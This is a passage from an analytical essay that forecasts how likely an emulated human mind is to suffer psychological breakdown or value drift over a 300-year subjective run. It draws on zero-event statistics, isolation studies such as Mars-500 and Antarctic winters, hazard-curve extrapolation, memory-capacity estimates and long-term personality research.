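Even if selection carries over perfectly, the studies are small. If nobody in a study left early, the true rate of leaving could be zero, or it could be higher and, by chance, not have shown up in so few people. Surgeons have the same problem with an operation that has never gone badly wrong. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends the rule of three, which puts the upper 95% limit on the risk at about 3/*n* after *n* operations without a disaster.

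The rule also works for time. If people leave at a constant rate of *r* per person-year, the chance that nobody leaves in *N* person-years is

P(nobody leaves) = e<sup>−rN</sup>

The chance of a clean record is 5% when *rN* is about 3, so the upper limit on *r* is about 3/*N*. At any higher rate, a clean record would occur less than 5% of the time.

Before applying the rule to Mars-500 and the two CHAPEA crews, a forecaster has to check that everyone stayed, because accounts of a mission can easily leave out a departure, as SIRIUS-21 shows. All six Mars-500 men stayed. *NASA's 1st year-long mock Mars mission wraps up in Houston* (2024) reports that four people entered CHAPEA in June 2023 and the same four came out in July 2024. For the second crew, NASA (2025) named four people at the start, and The Straits Times named the same four at the end.

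Six people stayed for 520 days and eight for 378, a total of 6,144 days, or about 16.8 person-years. The upper limit on the rate of leaving is 3 ÷ 16.8, or about 0.18 a year. At that rate, the chance that someone stays 100 years is e<sup>−17.8</sup>, about 2 in 100 million. But a rate of zero, at which no one ever leaves, fits the data just as well. So we can't tell from these fourteen people, who all stayed as they had promised, whether nearly everyone would leave within a century or no one would.

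It would be a mistake to quote the 2 in 100 million as a cautious forecast. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that upper limits may backfire when people feed them into further predictions, and recommends being "candid than conservative". The candid approach is to consider every possible rate, weight each by how plausible it is after seeing the data, and average the results. If all rates seemed equally plausible beforehand, the chance that someone stays *T* years has a simple form:

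P(stays T years) = N / (N + T)

For 100 years this gives 16.8 ÷ 116.8, or 14%. The starting assumption, or prior, strongly affects this result. The Jeffreys prior, another standard choice, gives more weight to rates near zero and changes the answer to the square root of the same fraction, about 38%. A forecaster could instead start from Jack Stuster's Antarctic figure of 6% a year for problems that need hospital care, and give it as much weight as one case in about 17 person-years.

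| How the forecaster treats the 14 people | Chance of staying 100 years | Chance of staying 300 years |
|---|---|---|
| Upper 95% limit, 0.18 a year | 2 in 100 million | Effectively none |
| All rates equally plausible beforehand | 14% | 5% |
| Jeffreys prior | 38% | 23% |
| Prior based on Stuster's 6% | 25% | 10% |
| Rate of zero | 100% | 100% |

All five rows use the same data. The middle three are the most defensible, and they differ only because of what the forecaster believed beforehand. They also assume that the rate of leaving stays the same for centuries.

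*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* also points out that combining upper limits compounds their pessimism. Suppose someone works out separate limits for leaving through illness, after a quarrel and out of boredom. None of these happened, so each limit is 0.18, and together they come to 0.54 a year. But nobody left for any reason, so applying the rule to all departures together gives 0.18. A forecaster concerned with several kinds of failure should apply the rule once to all of them together, provided that the studies would have detected each kind.

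The choice of missions also matters, because a list of missions that everyone completed is a selected sample. SIRIUS-21, from which one person withdrew with a sore arm, adds 1,233 person-days and brings the total to 20.2 person-years. If the withdrawal counts as a departure, the best estimate is one in 20.2 person-years, or about 0.05 a year, and the upper limit rises to 0.23, because the 3 in the rule becomes 4.7 with one event. If the person counts as censored, there are still no events, and the limit falls to 0.15. How the withdrawal is classified changes the limit more than adding the whole second CHAPEA crew would if the withdrawal already counted as a departure.

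The fourteen people count as only three observations of whether a group collapses, because members of a crew live through the same quarrels. The three crews lasted 3.5 years in total, and none collapsed. The rule gives an upper limit of 0.86 collapses per crew per year, so it's still possible that most such groups would collapse within a year.

### No emergencies in 120 person-years

Spaceflight has a much longer record without an emergency. Dev and colleagues state that no behavioural emergency requiring significant intervention or evacuation has occurred on any American flight, and estimate that NASA astronauts had spent about 120 person-years in space by 2016. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 3 ÷ 120, or 0.025 emergencies a year, about a seventh of the limit from the practice missions. At that upper limit, someone would have an 8% chance of going 100 years without an emergency,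 and a chance of about one in 1,800 of going 300.

NASA also has a statistical tool for forecasting medical problems, the Integrated Medical Model. One estimate based on it is that depression or anxiety causes between 0.000087 and 0.00032 emergencies per person-year. If those rates held for 300 years, a person's chance of avoiding an emergency would be between 91% and 97%. This forecast is optimistic because the model had no cases in space to draw on, so it used rates of illness in healthy people on the ground.

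Whether the record is clean depends on which people and events are counted. The same NASA review says that payload specialists, whom it distinguishes from astronauts, have reported behavioural emergencies. It also describes Soviet flights that ended early for apparently psychological reasons. In 1976 the crew of Soyuz-21 came home after complaining of a pungent smell that no other crew noticed and whose source nobody found. The two men had not been getting on, and Dev and colleagues suggest a shared delusion as one possible explanation. A forecaster who wants the rate for everyone who goes to space, not only career NASA astronauts, can't use zero.

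When researchers report a count of zero, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, recommends asking how thoroughly they looked and how many people they followed for how long. NASA's doctors check thoroughly, speaking to each astronaut on the space station every week, but astronauts have a reason not to tell them everything. The records do show milder trouble. Flight surgeons noted nine instances of behavioural symptoms during the first 40 space station expeditions, a rate of 0.62 per person-year. Two of the seven Americans who flew on Mir between 1995 and 1998 reported mild depressive symptoms. NASA's risk board, which counts such lesser problems, puts their likelihood on flights of one month to a year in its highest band, above 10% per person per year.

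The lack of cases among astronauts doesn't show that they are unusually tough, either. Among healthy men in their forties on the ground, about 2.9 in 1,000 develop depression each year. If astronauts were no hardier, there would still be a 71% chance of no cases in 120 person-years. In a similar calculation for women, Dev and colleagues multiply a rate of 7.1 anxiety cases per 1,000 person-years by 120 and report in their text an 85.2% chance of at least one case. But 0.852 is the expected number of cases, and the chance is 57%, as their table shows. Over 300 years, the same mistake would give chances well above 100%.

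A record with no medical evacuations does not show that the rate is zero. In January 2026 NASA cut a mission short for medical reasons for the first time, according to WHMI's *NASA brings astronauts home early after health issue first ever evacuation*. PBS's *NASA sends 4 astronauts back to Earth in first medical evacuation* reports that officials thought it riskier to leave the affected astronaut in orbit for another month. One case in more than 120 person-years is a rate below 0.01 per person-year, well within the upper limit of 0.025 that the rule of three gives for the earlier record.

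For a long deliberation, the bigger weakness is that the 120 person-years come from roughly 300 astronauts, who averaged less than five months each. The rule of three counts 300 people for five months the same as one person for 125 years, which is valid only if the hundredth year is no more dangerous than the first month.

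## Choosing a curve from years to centuries

Adding up person-years assumes that the hazard rate stays constant. The hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that an event, such as a breakdown, happens to someone who has not yet experienced it. Under that assumption, a forecaster needs to estimate only one number, even for 300 years. But if the rate rises or falls, the forecast depends mainly on how fast it changes, and the studies are too short to show that. People who plan missions to Mars have already faced this problem on a smaller scale.

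### From Antarctic winters to Mars

Jack Stuster's forecast for a Mars crew, which Dev and colleagues reproduce, openly projects isolation data past the stays they came from. It applies the Antarctic rate of 6% a year, which comes from five reports on winter stays, to the whole of a 905-day mission. The calculation is a multiplication:

expected events = hazard rate × years × people

For a crew of six, the expected number of serious problems is 0.06 × 2.48 × 6 = 0.893. Like their figure for women's anxiety, this is not a probability, but Dev and colleagues call it an 89.3% probability that a serious problem will occur. If problems happen independently, the chance of at least one is 1 − e<sup>−0.893</sup>, or 59%.

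Stuster also did the calculation for a shorter mission of 661 days, then repeated both calculations with the lower rate of 2% for the surface of Mars.

| Assumed yearly rate | Mission length | Expected problems in a crew of six | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% throughout | 905 days | 0.893 | 59% |
| 6% throughout | 661 days | 0.652 | 48% |
| 6% travelling, 2% on Mars | 905 days | 0.534 | 41% |
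| 6% travelling, 2% on Mars | 661 days | 0.626 | 47% |

The longer mission is riskier if the rate is constant, but safer if the surface is easier than travelling, because its crew would travel for only 360 days and the other crew for 621. The two assumptions fit the Antarctic data equally well but lead to opposite choices, even for missions of three years or less.

The running example lasts 300 years, about 120 times as long as the longer mission. At a constant 6% a year, one deliberator would have 18 serious problems on average in that time, and the chance of having none would be e<sup>−18</sup>, or about 1.5 in 100 million. Even at 2%, the chance would be only about one in 400.

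### Rates that count different events

Many rates other than Stuster's 6% are available, but they count different events. *Safe Passage* (2001), a review of astronaut health care by the Institute of Medicine, an American advisory body, collected several. Its committee still judged the spaceflight data "clearly insufficient" for projecting behavioural problems on missions beyond Earth orbit.

Some of the published rates also need recalculating. Two psychiatric events among the seven Americans on Mir give a rate of 0.77 per person-year, but the review reports it as 0.77 percent a year, a hundred times lower. For the Space Shuttle, Dev and colleagues write that one behavioural symptom occurred every 2.87 person-years, but their table shows 2.87 symptoms per person-year.

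The submarine figures are harder to correct. The Institute of Medicine reports that in four studies, psychiatric disorders that made submariners miss at least a day's work or led to evacuation occurred 0.44 to 2.8 times per man-year. But one of those studies recorded 1,685 medical events of all kinds in about 12,000 person-years, or 0.14 per person-year, so its rate for psychiatric disorders alone can't have reached 0.44. The figures make sense if they are rates per hundred man-years, and they are listed that way in the table below.

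Evacuations provide a cleaner count. The Institute of Medicine lists 332 medical evacuations from American submarines in the Atlantic between 1993 and 1996, 41 of them for psychiatric illness. Applying that share to the overall evacuation rate it reports gives about three psychiatric evacuations per 1,000 person-years.

| Group | Event counted | Rate per person-year | Expected in 300 years |
|---|---|---|---|
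| Shuttle crews | Any behavioural sign or symptom | 2.8 | 840 |
| Americans on Mir | Reported psychiatric event | 0.77 | 230 |
| Space station crews | Symptom in a flight surgeon's records | 0.62 | 190 |
| Antarctic winter staff, Stuster | Problem serious enough for hospital | 0.06 | 18 |
| Submariners | Disorder costing a day's work | 0.004 to 0.028 | 1 to 8 |
| Submariners | Psychiatric evacuation | 0.003 | 0.9 |

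Even before anyone chooses a curve, the expected number of events in 300 years ranges from about one to more than 800, mostly because the definitions of an event differ. The definitions in the Antarctic and submarine rows are closest to mental breakdown, but the rates in those rows still differ by a factor of two or more.

The Antarctic evidence also varies. The Institute of Medicine quotes a 2.3 percent rate of mental disorders among Australians who spent six months together over the winter, but doesn't state whether the rate is per winter or per year. If it is per winter, the yearly rate is about 4.6 percent, not far from Stuster's.

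NASA similarly used submarine records to estimate that a crew of five to seven would have about one major medical event during a three-year mission. That is 5% to 7% per person per year for illnesses and injuries of every kind, about the same as Stuster's 6% for behavioural problems alone. Perhaps Antarctic winters are much harder on the mind than submarine patrols, which last two or three months, or perhaps one of the estimates is wrong.

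A forecaster also has to multiply each rate by the right amount of time. During the first 41 expeditions to the space station, Dev and colleagues know of one behavioural event that may have affected a mission's objectives, and it followed the unexpected death of an astronaut's parent. How often such news arrives depends on how much time passes outside the emulation. If a deliberator's family had a 2% chance of a bereavement each year (an invented figure), the chance during the 110-day run would be about 0.6%. Multiplying by the 300 years the deliberator experiences would wrongly predict six bereavements.

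### Three curves that agree for one year

If the hazard rate *h*(*t*) changes with the year *t*, the expected number of events by year *T* is the area under its curve up to that year, *H*(*T*), and the chance of having no event is e<sup>−*H*(*T*)</sup>. Each of the three possible curves below gives 0.06 expected serious problems in the first year, which matches Stuster's Antarctic figure.

- Constant: *h*(*t*) = 0.06, so *H*(*T*) = 0.06*T*
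- Rising: *h*(*t*) = 0.12*t*, so *H*(*T*) = 0.06*T*<sup>2</sup>
- Falling: *h*(*t*) = 0.0866 / (1 + *t*), so *H*(*T*) = 0.0866 ln(1 + *T*)

A rising hazard would make sense if isolation wears people down a little more every year, and a falling one if they find the beginning hardest and then adapt.

| Time in isolation | Chance of no serious problem, rising | Constant | Falling |
|---|---|---|---|
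| 1 year | 94% | 94% | 94% |
| 905 days | 69% | 86% | 90% |
| 10 years | 0.2% | 55% | 81% |
| 100 years | Effectively none | 0.2% | 67% |
| 300 years | Effectively none | 1.5 in 100 million | 61% |

The curves' predictions already differ widely at ten years, which the deliberator would reach on the fourth day of the run. Data from more Antarctic winters would do little to show which curve is right. Under the constant curve, half of the first year's problems would happen in the first six months, and under the falling curve 58% would. Researchers would need about 270 serious problems to tell the two apart reliably by comparing the halves of the year, which at 6% a year means observing about 4,500 people.

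The forecast also depends on how fast the hazard falls. The 1 in 1 + *t* means the hazard halves after one year. If it took ten years to halve, with the same 0.06 expected problems in year one, the chance of getting through 300 years would drop from 61% to about 11%. These two curves are even harder to distinguish with one-year studies.

A falling hazard doesn't necessarily mean that anyone adapts, because people who break down leave the group still at risk and the sturdier ones remain. In the invented example from the discussion of screening, half the candidates have a 1% yearly rate of breakdown and half have 10%. Their average rate falls from 5.5% to about 1% after 50 years because nearly everyone in the fragile half has broken down, even though no individual's rate has changed. About 2.5% of the whole group would last 300 years, far more than a constant 5.5% rate would allow, but a member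 of the fragile half would have practically no chance of lasting that long. Ten copies of one person would all belong to the same half, so the falling average would not help a project that had picked a fragile person.

Uncertainty about the departure rate also makes the estimated risk fall over time, even if the true risk stays the same. Each additional year without a departure makes a low rate more likely. The average over all plausible rates, which gave the 14 volunteers a 14% chance of staying a century, therefore already includes this decline.

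### What the long stays show about the shape

Longer missions make a psychiatric disorder more likely under all three curves, even the falling one, because each added month adds some risk. Evidence for a rising hazard would have to show that the monthly risk is higher later in a mission than earlier.

Stuster has sometimes sounded as if he expected the hazard to rise. In an interview in Popular Science's *What astronaut diaries tell us about the perils of a mission*, he objected to a NASA plan to lengthen each leg of the journey to Mars from about six months to a year, and the magazine reports his view that the risk of psychological problems would "skyrocket". A constant hazard of 6% a year would only double the expected number of problems on the way, so either he considers doubling alarming enough or he suspects that the hazard rises.

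The best evidence for a rising hazard comes from 16 astronauts on the space station who rated their stress every four days for about six months. Stress increased in half of them, stayed about the same in a quarter and fell in a quarter. Across the whole group, stress seemed to rise faster over time. The astronauts whose stress increased also tended to sleep less and feel more exhausted. Projected to the length of a Mars mission, the trend reached levels that Dev and colleagues thought people would struggle to sustain without harm to their thinking, behaviour or health. But they add that stress might level off, and that six-month missions can't show when.

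The Mars-500 crew, who stayed almost three times as long, provide a rough check. Basner and colleagues reported that the crew's average stress rating was 12.4 out of 100 in the first quarter of the mission, then 14.6, 15.1 and 14.9. Stress rose early and then levelled off, as Dev and colleagues thought it might on longer missions. Six men on the ground can't settle what would happen in space, but extending the trend from the first two quarters would have predicted a rating of about 19 in the last quarter. Most individual reactions also appeared early and persisted, which fits a plateau better than a steady rise or a recovery.

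Some researchers expect a dip in the third quarter of a mission, the "third-quarter phenomenon", rather than a steady rise or a plateau. Stuster (2010), in *Behavioral Issues Associated With Long Duration Space Expeditions*, analysed private journals that ten astronauts kept on the space station. For each quarter of the mission, he subtracted the share of negative entries from the share of positive ones. The score fell in the third quarter for six of the ten astronauts, and for nine of the ten when he counted only entries about adjusting to life on board. Some studies of Antarctic crews found similar dips, but a team that measured mood on 21 scales during nine expeditions to Mir and the space station found none, and Basner and colleagues found none on Mars-500.

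If the dip exists, its timing seems to depend on how much of the mission is left, because researchers have reported it on stays of very different lengths. A deliberator who knew the run would last 300 years might feel worst between years 150 and 225, while one with no end date might not have a third quarter. Measuring how people feel after a given number of days would miss the cause. It would be more useful to know how they react to the time remaining, but nobody has studied this in people with 150 years left.

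The journals also contain evidence against a steady rise in trouble. Astronauts answered questions before, during and after their stays, and halfway through they reported 24% less difficulty than they had expected before launch. Interpersonal problems increased by 20% in the second half but stayed below the level they had predicted. In an earlier study of French diaries from Antarctica and remote islands, writers on stays of 69 to 180 days were more negative than those on stays of 230 to 363 days. This is the opposite of what we would expect if the hazard rose with time, though the places and people may also have differed.

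The English prison research makes a steeply rising curve look unlikely. Nearly one in five of the young life-sentenced prisoners had gone to a psychiatric hospital at some point. Under the rising curve, 78% of men would have had a serious problem within five years. Almost half of the men in the survey had served at least that long, so more than a third of the prisoners should have gone to hospital, about twice the actual share. A constant 6% hazard or a falling one fits the hospital figure much better, but prisoners who live among hundreds of others may not be a good guide to someone who doesn't.

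Harm can also appear after a study ends. The Institute of Medicine describes a follow-up study in which people who had wintered in Antarctica had more illness than expected after they came home, including heart attacks and suicides. Other studies had not replicated the finding, and returning home is itself stressful. But if some harm takes years to appear, data that end with the stay will understate the hazard, and a forecaster may mistake the delay for adaptation.

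### A line through four averages

The Mars-500 depression scores show how wrong a fitted curve can be outside the data. The straight line that best fits the crew's four quarterly averages (1.5, 1.4, 3.1 and 2.8) rises by 0.56 points every 130 days. Extended, it reaches the maximum score of 100 after about 63 years and an impossible average of about 470 by year 300.

Nobody would publish an impossible score for year 300, but the same line gives a score of about 32 at 20 years, which would be easy to publish because nothing looks wrong with it. The impossible score shows that the line must bend somewhere, but not where. The bend could come before year 20, so being possible doesn't make the score of 32 more reliable.

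Other curves that look just as reasonable give very different answers. If the crew settled at a new level after the midpoint, the average would stay near 3 for the whole 300 years. A step from 1.45 to 2.95 accounts for 98% of the variation between the four averages, while the line accounts for 68%. But four points are easy to fit well if you can choose where to put the step. A forecaster who extended the decline between the last two quarters would predict no depression after about three more years.

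The same method applied to another Mars-500 scale makes isolation look good for people. The crew's ratings of physical exhaustion fell from 23.4 in the first quarter to 18.0 in the last. A straight line through the four averages reaches zero after about five years, so the deliberator would be full of energy from the second day of the run onward.

The crew filled in 444 depression questionnaires, but more frequent measurements would not help much because they would still cover only 520 days. A statistical program could report a narrow margin of error for the slope, because it assumes that the true curve is a line and estimates only which line. Most of the risk is that this assumption is wrong, and the margin of error does not include that risk.

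Scores and events also need different curves. A score out of 100 has to level off eventually, but the number of breakdowns can increase for as long as the run lasts. The total risk can therefore keep growing after the crew's average mood has levelled off. If low mood settles at a level that causes a serious problem in 6% of people a year, a deliberator would still face an average of 18 serious problems over 300 years.

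### Problems that people recover from

Eighteen serious problems in 300 years would not necessarily ruin the deliberation, because the chance of 1.5 in 100 million is only the chance of never having one. If problems begin at a rate of λ a year while the deliberator is well, and end at a rate of μ a year while the deliberator is ill, then in the long run

share of time spent ill = λ / (λ + μ)

If λ is 0.06 and problems last six months on average, then μ is 2 and the deliberator would be ill about 3% of the time, or nine years out of 300. That might be acceptable, as long as the deliberator didn't settle any important question during those years.

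The forecast then depends on the chance *p* that each problem permanently ends the deliberator's useful work. With 18 problems, the chance that the run survives is e<sup>−18*p*</sup>.

| Chance that a serious problem is permanent | Chance of getting through 300 years |
|---|---|
| 1% | 84% |
| 5% | 41% |
| 10% | 17% |
| 100% | 1.5 in 100 million |

For a 90% chance of getting through the deliberation, no more than about one problem in 170 could be permanent. The isolation studies can't show what share of problems would be permanent, because the crews went home. Antarctic staff who fall ill in winter can leave in spring, and an astronaut with depression can look forward to landing. The deliberator would have to recover in the conditions that caused the illness. Valery Polyakov recovered from a mild mood disturbance while still in orbit, but crewmember *e* on Mars-500 kept reporting symptoms.

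The formula also assumes that every recovery is complete. People who have had one episode of major depression are more likely to have another, and the risk tends to increase with each episode. If this also happened to an emulation, the hazard would rise after the first problem even if it had been constant until then. The 18 would be an underestimate, and the problems would cluster towards the end of the run, when the deliberator is writing the conclusion.

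Lasting changes in values fit this model poorly. A deliberator is likely to approve of its new values, so there may be no recovery rate to estimate, and small changes would accumulate. If the changes went in random directions, the typical distance from the starting values would grow with the square root of time and be about 17 times as great after 300 years as after one. If they all went in the same direction, for example towards indifference to people outside, the distance would be 300 times as great. A yearly questionnaire could show the same small change in both cases.

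### How medicine and toxicology extend short studies

Doctors and health officials often have to predict outcomes beyond the end of a study. A cancer drug trial may follow patients for three years, while the agency deciding whether to pay for the drug needs to know how long they will live on average. Agencies such as Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence expect analysts to fit several standard curves, in which the risk of death stays constant, rises or falls over time, and to show how much the result depends on the choice. Curves that fit the trial equally well can give very different life expectancies, so analysts also compare them with longer records of similar patients and ask doctors which ones are believable.

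Unlike a forecaster of isolation, analysts in these studies know that everyone dies eventually, and they can check their curves against the well-known death rates of the general population. If a curve predicts that cancer patients will one day be less likely to die than healthy people of the same age, the analyst uses the ordinary death rate from that point on.

The falling curve for isolation fails a similar check. By year 300 its hazard is about 0.03% a year, a tenth of the 0.29% rate of depression among healthy men in their forties. If the hazard can't fall below 0.29%, the curve flattens after about 29 years, and the chance of getting through 300 years without a serious problem drops from 61% to 34%. The comparison is rough because many cases of depression never need hospital treatment, so the right limit may be below 0.29%, but a limit of zero is hard to defend.

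Toxicology is a closer parallel, since toxicologists often have to protect people from lifelong exposure to a chemical after testing it on rats for 90 days. A rat lives about two years, so the result has to be extended about eightfold. The US Environmental Protection Agency divides the dose that did no harm by up to 10. European guidance normally uses a factor of 2 for a 90-day study and 6 for a 28-day one. The agencies chose these factors partly by looking at chemicals tested for both short and long periods and seeing how much lower the harmless dose was in the longer study.

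Even toxicology's generous factor of eight would extend Mars-500's 520 days to only about eleven and a half years, which the deliberator would live through in the first four days or so of the run. Albert Woodfox's four decades in solitary, multiplied by eight, would cover the whole 300 years. But he is one person, and we heard of him because he survived. Toxicologists would not accept a test on a single animal, even without that bias. They also extrapolate only to the end of a normal lifetime, which the deliberator would pass in the first third of the run.

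Toxicologists use these factors to set a dose that is probably safe, not to predict how many people would fall ill at a higher one. In the same way, an overseer could use a factor of ten to decide how long to let the first emulation run before stopping to examine it. Multiplying Stuster's 6% by ten to get a forecast would be a mistake, for the same reason that the upper limit from the rule of three makes a poor prediction.

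Haber's rule in toxicology holds that the harm from a gas depends on its concentration multiplied by the time people breathe it. For isolation, this would mean that a deliberator who was half as isolated could last twice as long, which would help in deciding how many calls to allow. The rule works best over short exposures and when the body does not repair the damage. It fails for many substances that people can clear, because a low dose may do no harm however long it lasts. Regular calls might therefore cut the risk by much more than half if people can recover from loneliness between them, but otherwise the harm would build up despite the calls.

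None of these rules selects the right curve for isolation, but comparing several, as is done in medicine, shows what the forecast depends on. Over 300 years, the rising and constant curves both give practically no chance of avoiding a serious problem, so the forecast is almost exactly the probability that the hazard falls multiplied by the chance of avoiding one if it does. With the limit set by ordinary depression, someone who thinks a falling hazard is 50% likely should put the chance of 300 years without a serious problem at about 17%, while someone who thinks it 10% likely should put it at about 3%, even if they agree about every result from Mars-500, the space station and Antarctica.

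## What living for centuries might do by itself

Someone emulated at 40 would pass 122, the greatest documented human age, about thirty days into the run, with eighty days left. Every curve in the last section comes from people younger than that. If human minds start to go wrong at 150, no crew member, prisoner or hospital patient has lived long enough for researchers to observe it.

Even a weak late effect could ruin a forecast. The falling curve, with its floor set by ordinary depression, gave a 34% chance of 300 years without a serious problem. Suppose that great age added a risk of 1% a year from year 80 onwards (an invented figure). The chance of escaping that added risk for the remaining 220 years is e<sup>−2.2</sup>, or 11%, so the chance of escaping both risks is about 4%. More data from Mars-500 or Antarctica could never reveal the extra 1%. A forecaster has to rely on arguments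 about how minds work and on the few studies that followed people for most of a lifetime.

### Whether a memory can fill up

In 1986 the psychologist Thomas Landauer treated memory as a telephone line that carries information from the past to the future, and estimated how much gets through. *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?* (Merkle, 1988) explains his method. Landauer gathered experiments in which people read text, looked at pictures or listened to music, then answered questions about it minutes or days later. Many of the questions were multiple choice, so even a vague memory helped. He often subtracted the score of people who had never seen the material, then divided the remainder by the time the learners had spent on it. The result was close to two bits a second for every kind of material, where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question with even odds.

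Storing two bits a second for 16 waking hours a day comes to about 42 million bits a year. Someone who lives to 80 would store about 3.4 billion bits, which would fit on a CD. The deliberator would add about 12.6 billion in 300 years.

A human brain has between 10<sup>13</sup> and 10<sup>15</sup> synapses. If each one held a single bit, even the lowest count would be enough to store about 240,000 years of learning at the rate Landauer estimated. If the true rate were ten times higher, there would still be room for about 24,000 years.

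However, the comparison assumes that the apparently spare synapses could store more memories. A lifetime's memories take up one bit for every 3,000 synapses at the lowest count, and one for every 300,000 at the highest. The brain may be nearly empty at 80, or it may be nearly full because it needs thousands of synapses to store one bit reliably, while also using them to see, walk and talk. Merkle points out that the brain is highly redundant, so we can't assume that every synapse adds to its capacity. If the brain is nearly full at 80, a deliberator emulated at 40 would need about four times the capacity by the end.

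Landauer's method misses skills such as riding a bicycle, which makes its estimate too low, and counts memories that people still had after a few days but may have lost after a few years, which could make it too high. *Graceful forgetting* (de Cheveigné, 2025) describes the published estimates of capacity as very disparate, and lists places other than synapses where a brain might store information, including the branches of neurons and molecules of RNA. A living brain might therefore store far more than its synapses alone could hold, but an emulation would have only the stores that its designers had modelled.

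De Cheveigné argues that people fit an endless stream of experience into a limited memory by summarising it again and again, like a diarist who may keep only 1,000 words and has to rewrite the whole diary every day. On this view, a deliberator could always store new thoughts, but their memory of year 40 would become shorter and vaguer each time it was summarised to make room for newer ones.

Some summaries remain more useful than others once the details are forgotten. Someone who remembers that their past measurements averaged 7, and now gets a 10, can't work out the new average without knowing how many measurements there were. If there was one, the new average is 8.5, and if there were 99, it is 7.03. Similarly, a deliberator who remembers reaching a conclusion in year 40, but not how strong the case for it was, can't tell whether a new objection should overturn the conclusion or barely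 weaken it. The easiest response is to repeat the conclusion, which an overseer would see as a stock reply to every argument.

Written notes would help a lot. A deliberator who wrote 1,000 words a day would have about 110 million words after 300 years, and could read them all in two and a half years of eight-hour days. But they would have to know that something was missing before they looked for it.

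### Slower because they know more

Even a mind with room for centuries of memories might take longer to search them. De Cheveigné notes that comparing every stored item with every other takes effort that grows with the square of the number of items. If the deliberator remembered 300 years as fully as most people remember 80, that kind of search would take about 14 times as long. A good index would make it far faster, but nobody knows how well the brain's own index would work with that many memories.

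In *The Myth of Cognitive Decline*, Ramscar, Hendrix and colleagues (2014) argue that accumulated learning already changes how ordinary people perform on mental tests as they age. Older adults do worse on many of these tests, which most researchers take as a sign that the brain is wearing out. Ramscar's team built computer models that learned more and more, as people do with age, and gave them the tests. The models' results changed much as people's do, although nothing in them had deteriorated.

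In one standard test, people memorise arbitrary pairs of words. Older people find this harder, and Ramscar's team explains that they have spent decades learning which words don't go together, so a pair like "jug" and "parliament" conflicts with what they know. Medical Xpress (2014) quotes Ramscar as saying that "the brains of older people do not get weak" and simply know more.

Many specialists in ageing doubt that learning alone explains why people slow down as they get older. The psychologist Timothy Salthouse has argued since the 1990s that the nervous system processes information more slowly with age, and that this accounts for much of the decline in memory and reasoning. Older people are also slower at tasks that need little knowledge, such as pressing a button when a light comes on. And among people of the same age, those who know more words tend to recognise words faster, which counts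 against the idea that a large vocabulary slows people down. A model that reproduces the pattern without any decay shows that learning could be responsible, but decay could produce much the same pattern, and both probably contribute.

Ramscar's view is more cheerful for most readers but worse for an emulation. If worn-out cells cause the slowing, the designers can leave the wear out of the model, and the deliberator might think as quickly at 300 as at 30. If knowledge causes it, a perfect copy of a healthy brain would keep slowing as long as it kept learning. Faster hardware would shorten the run for people outside, but the deliberator would still need more subjective time for each thought, so the later centuries would yield less thinking than the earlier ones.

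The two explanations also make the deliberator's test scores hard to interpret. If the deliberator answered more slowly each decade, the cause could be a fault in its learning rules or the amount it had to consider. The Tübingen team concluded that older people need different tests that allow for how much they know, but nobody has designed one for a 200-year-old.

### Hanson's limit of a century or two

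In *The Age of Em* (2016), a book about a society of emulated minds, Robin Hanson estimates that emulated workers would grow too inflexible after a century or two. He compares them to large software, which gets harder to change each time programmers adapt it to new demands, until it's easier to start again. He expects something similar of a mind that has spent a century adapting to one set of tasks, even if its cells never age.

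Hanson also gives an economic reason for replacing old workers. An employer with a copy of a worker from an earlier age can train that copy for a new job, so the older worker could lose the work without being bad at it. Hanson expects the economy of emulations to double about every month, and a month at 1,000 times human speed is 83 subjective years. A worker's early training would therefore stay useful for most of a career, so the inflexibility would come mainly from the worker's own experience and not from changes in the world. Old workers could retire cheaply, because the cost of running an emulation is roughly proportional to its speed. A retired deliberator slowed to ordinary human speed would cost about a thousandth as much to run.

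The figure is uncertain because nobody has observed an emulated worker and the comparison with software is only an analogy. According to *Book Review: Age of Em*, Hanson expected his analysis to be useful for at least 30% of future situations if his main assumptions hold, and for at least 10% without assuming they do.

His limit also concerns people in competition. A deliberator doesn't have to beat a younger rival at everything, and may gain more from two centuries of reading than they lose in quickness. But to deliberate well, they must be able to give up a view they have held for a hundred years, which is especially hard for inflexible people.

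If Hanson is right, the obvious remedy is a relay, in which three copies of the same person each work for a century and each later copy starts by reading the earlier notes. A century's notes at 1,000 words a day take about ten months to read, so the second and third copies would spend a total of two and a half years reading, less than 1% of the 300 years. But reading an argument may not be as good as having thought it through, as people may find when they return to their own lecture notes after twenty years.

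### Personality over sixty years

Most people expect to be recognisably themselves in old age, and studies have found mixed evidence for this. Researchers measure a group's personalities, measure them again decades later and calculate the correlation. For a trait such as conscientiousness, the correlation is 1 if everyone keeps their place in the ranking from least to most conscientious, and 0 if the early ranking is no help in predicting the later one.

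The longest of these studies began in Scotland around 1950, when teachers rated 1,208 pupils, aged about 14, on six characteristics such as perseverance and self-confidence. Harris, Brett and colleagues looked for the pupils again in 2012 for *Personality Stability From Age 14 to Age 77 Years* (2016), and 174 agreed to take part. They rated themselves on the same six characteristics, and a friend or relative of each also rated them.

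Harris and colleagues also collected the results of earlier studies over shorter periods.

| Age at first measurement | Years until the second | Who | Correlations for different traits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle age | 30 | 99 American men | 0.28 to 0.74 |
| 6 to 12 | About 40 | 799 Hawaiians | 0.00 to 0.29 |
| About 22 | 45 | Harvard alumni | 0.19 to 0.38 |
| 5 to 7 | About 50 | Children followed to late adulthood | 0.16 to 0.38 |
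| About 14 | 63 | 174 Scots | None significantly above zero; the highest was 0.12 |

The Scottish result is less dramatic than it looks. In old age, the participants' self-ratings agreed only moderately with those of the friend or relative, with correlations between 0.26 and 0.48. If two people rating the same person in the same year agree so little, a teacher and a friend rating that person 63 years apart can't agree much either, even if the person hasn't changed. When Harris and colleagues used a model that allowed for differences between raters, they found correlations over the 63 years of 0.26 for stable moods and 0.22 for conscientiousness, though the second was not quite significant. The other four characteristics still showed no clear stability.

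In a different study, Rodica Damian and colleagues followed people from age 16 to 66. Neuroscience News' *16 Going On 66* quotes Damian as saying that people's rankings on personality traits stayed fairly consistent. On average, people also became more conscientious, agreeable and emotionally stable, although some changed for the worse. For a single deliberator, what matters is how much that person changes, and rankings can't show this. If everyone in a group became twice as ruthless, the correlation between their earlier and later scores would still be 1.

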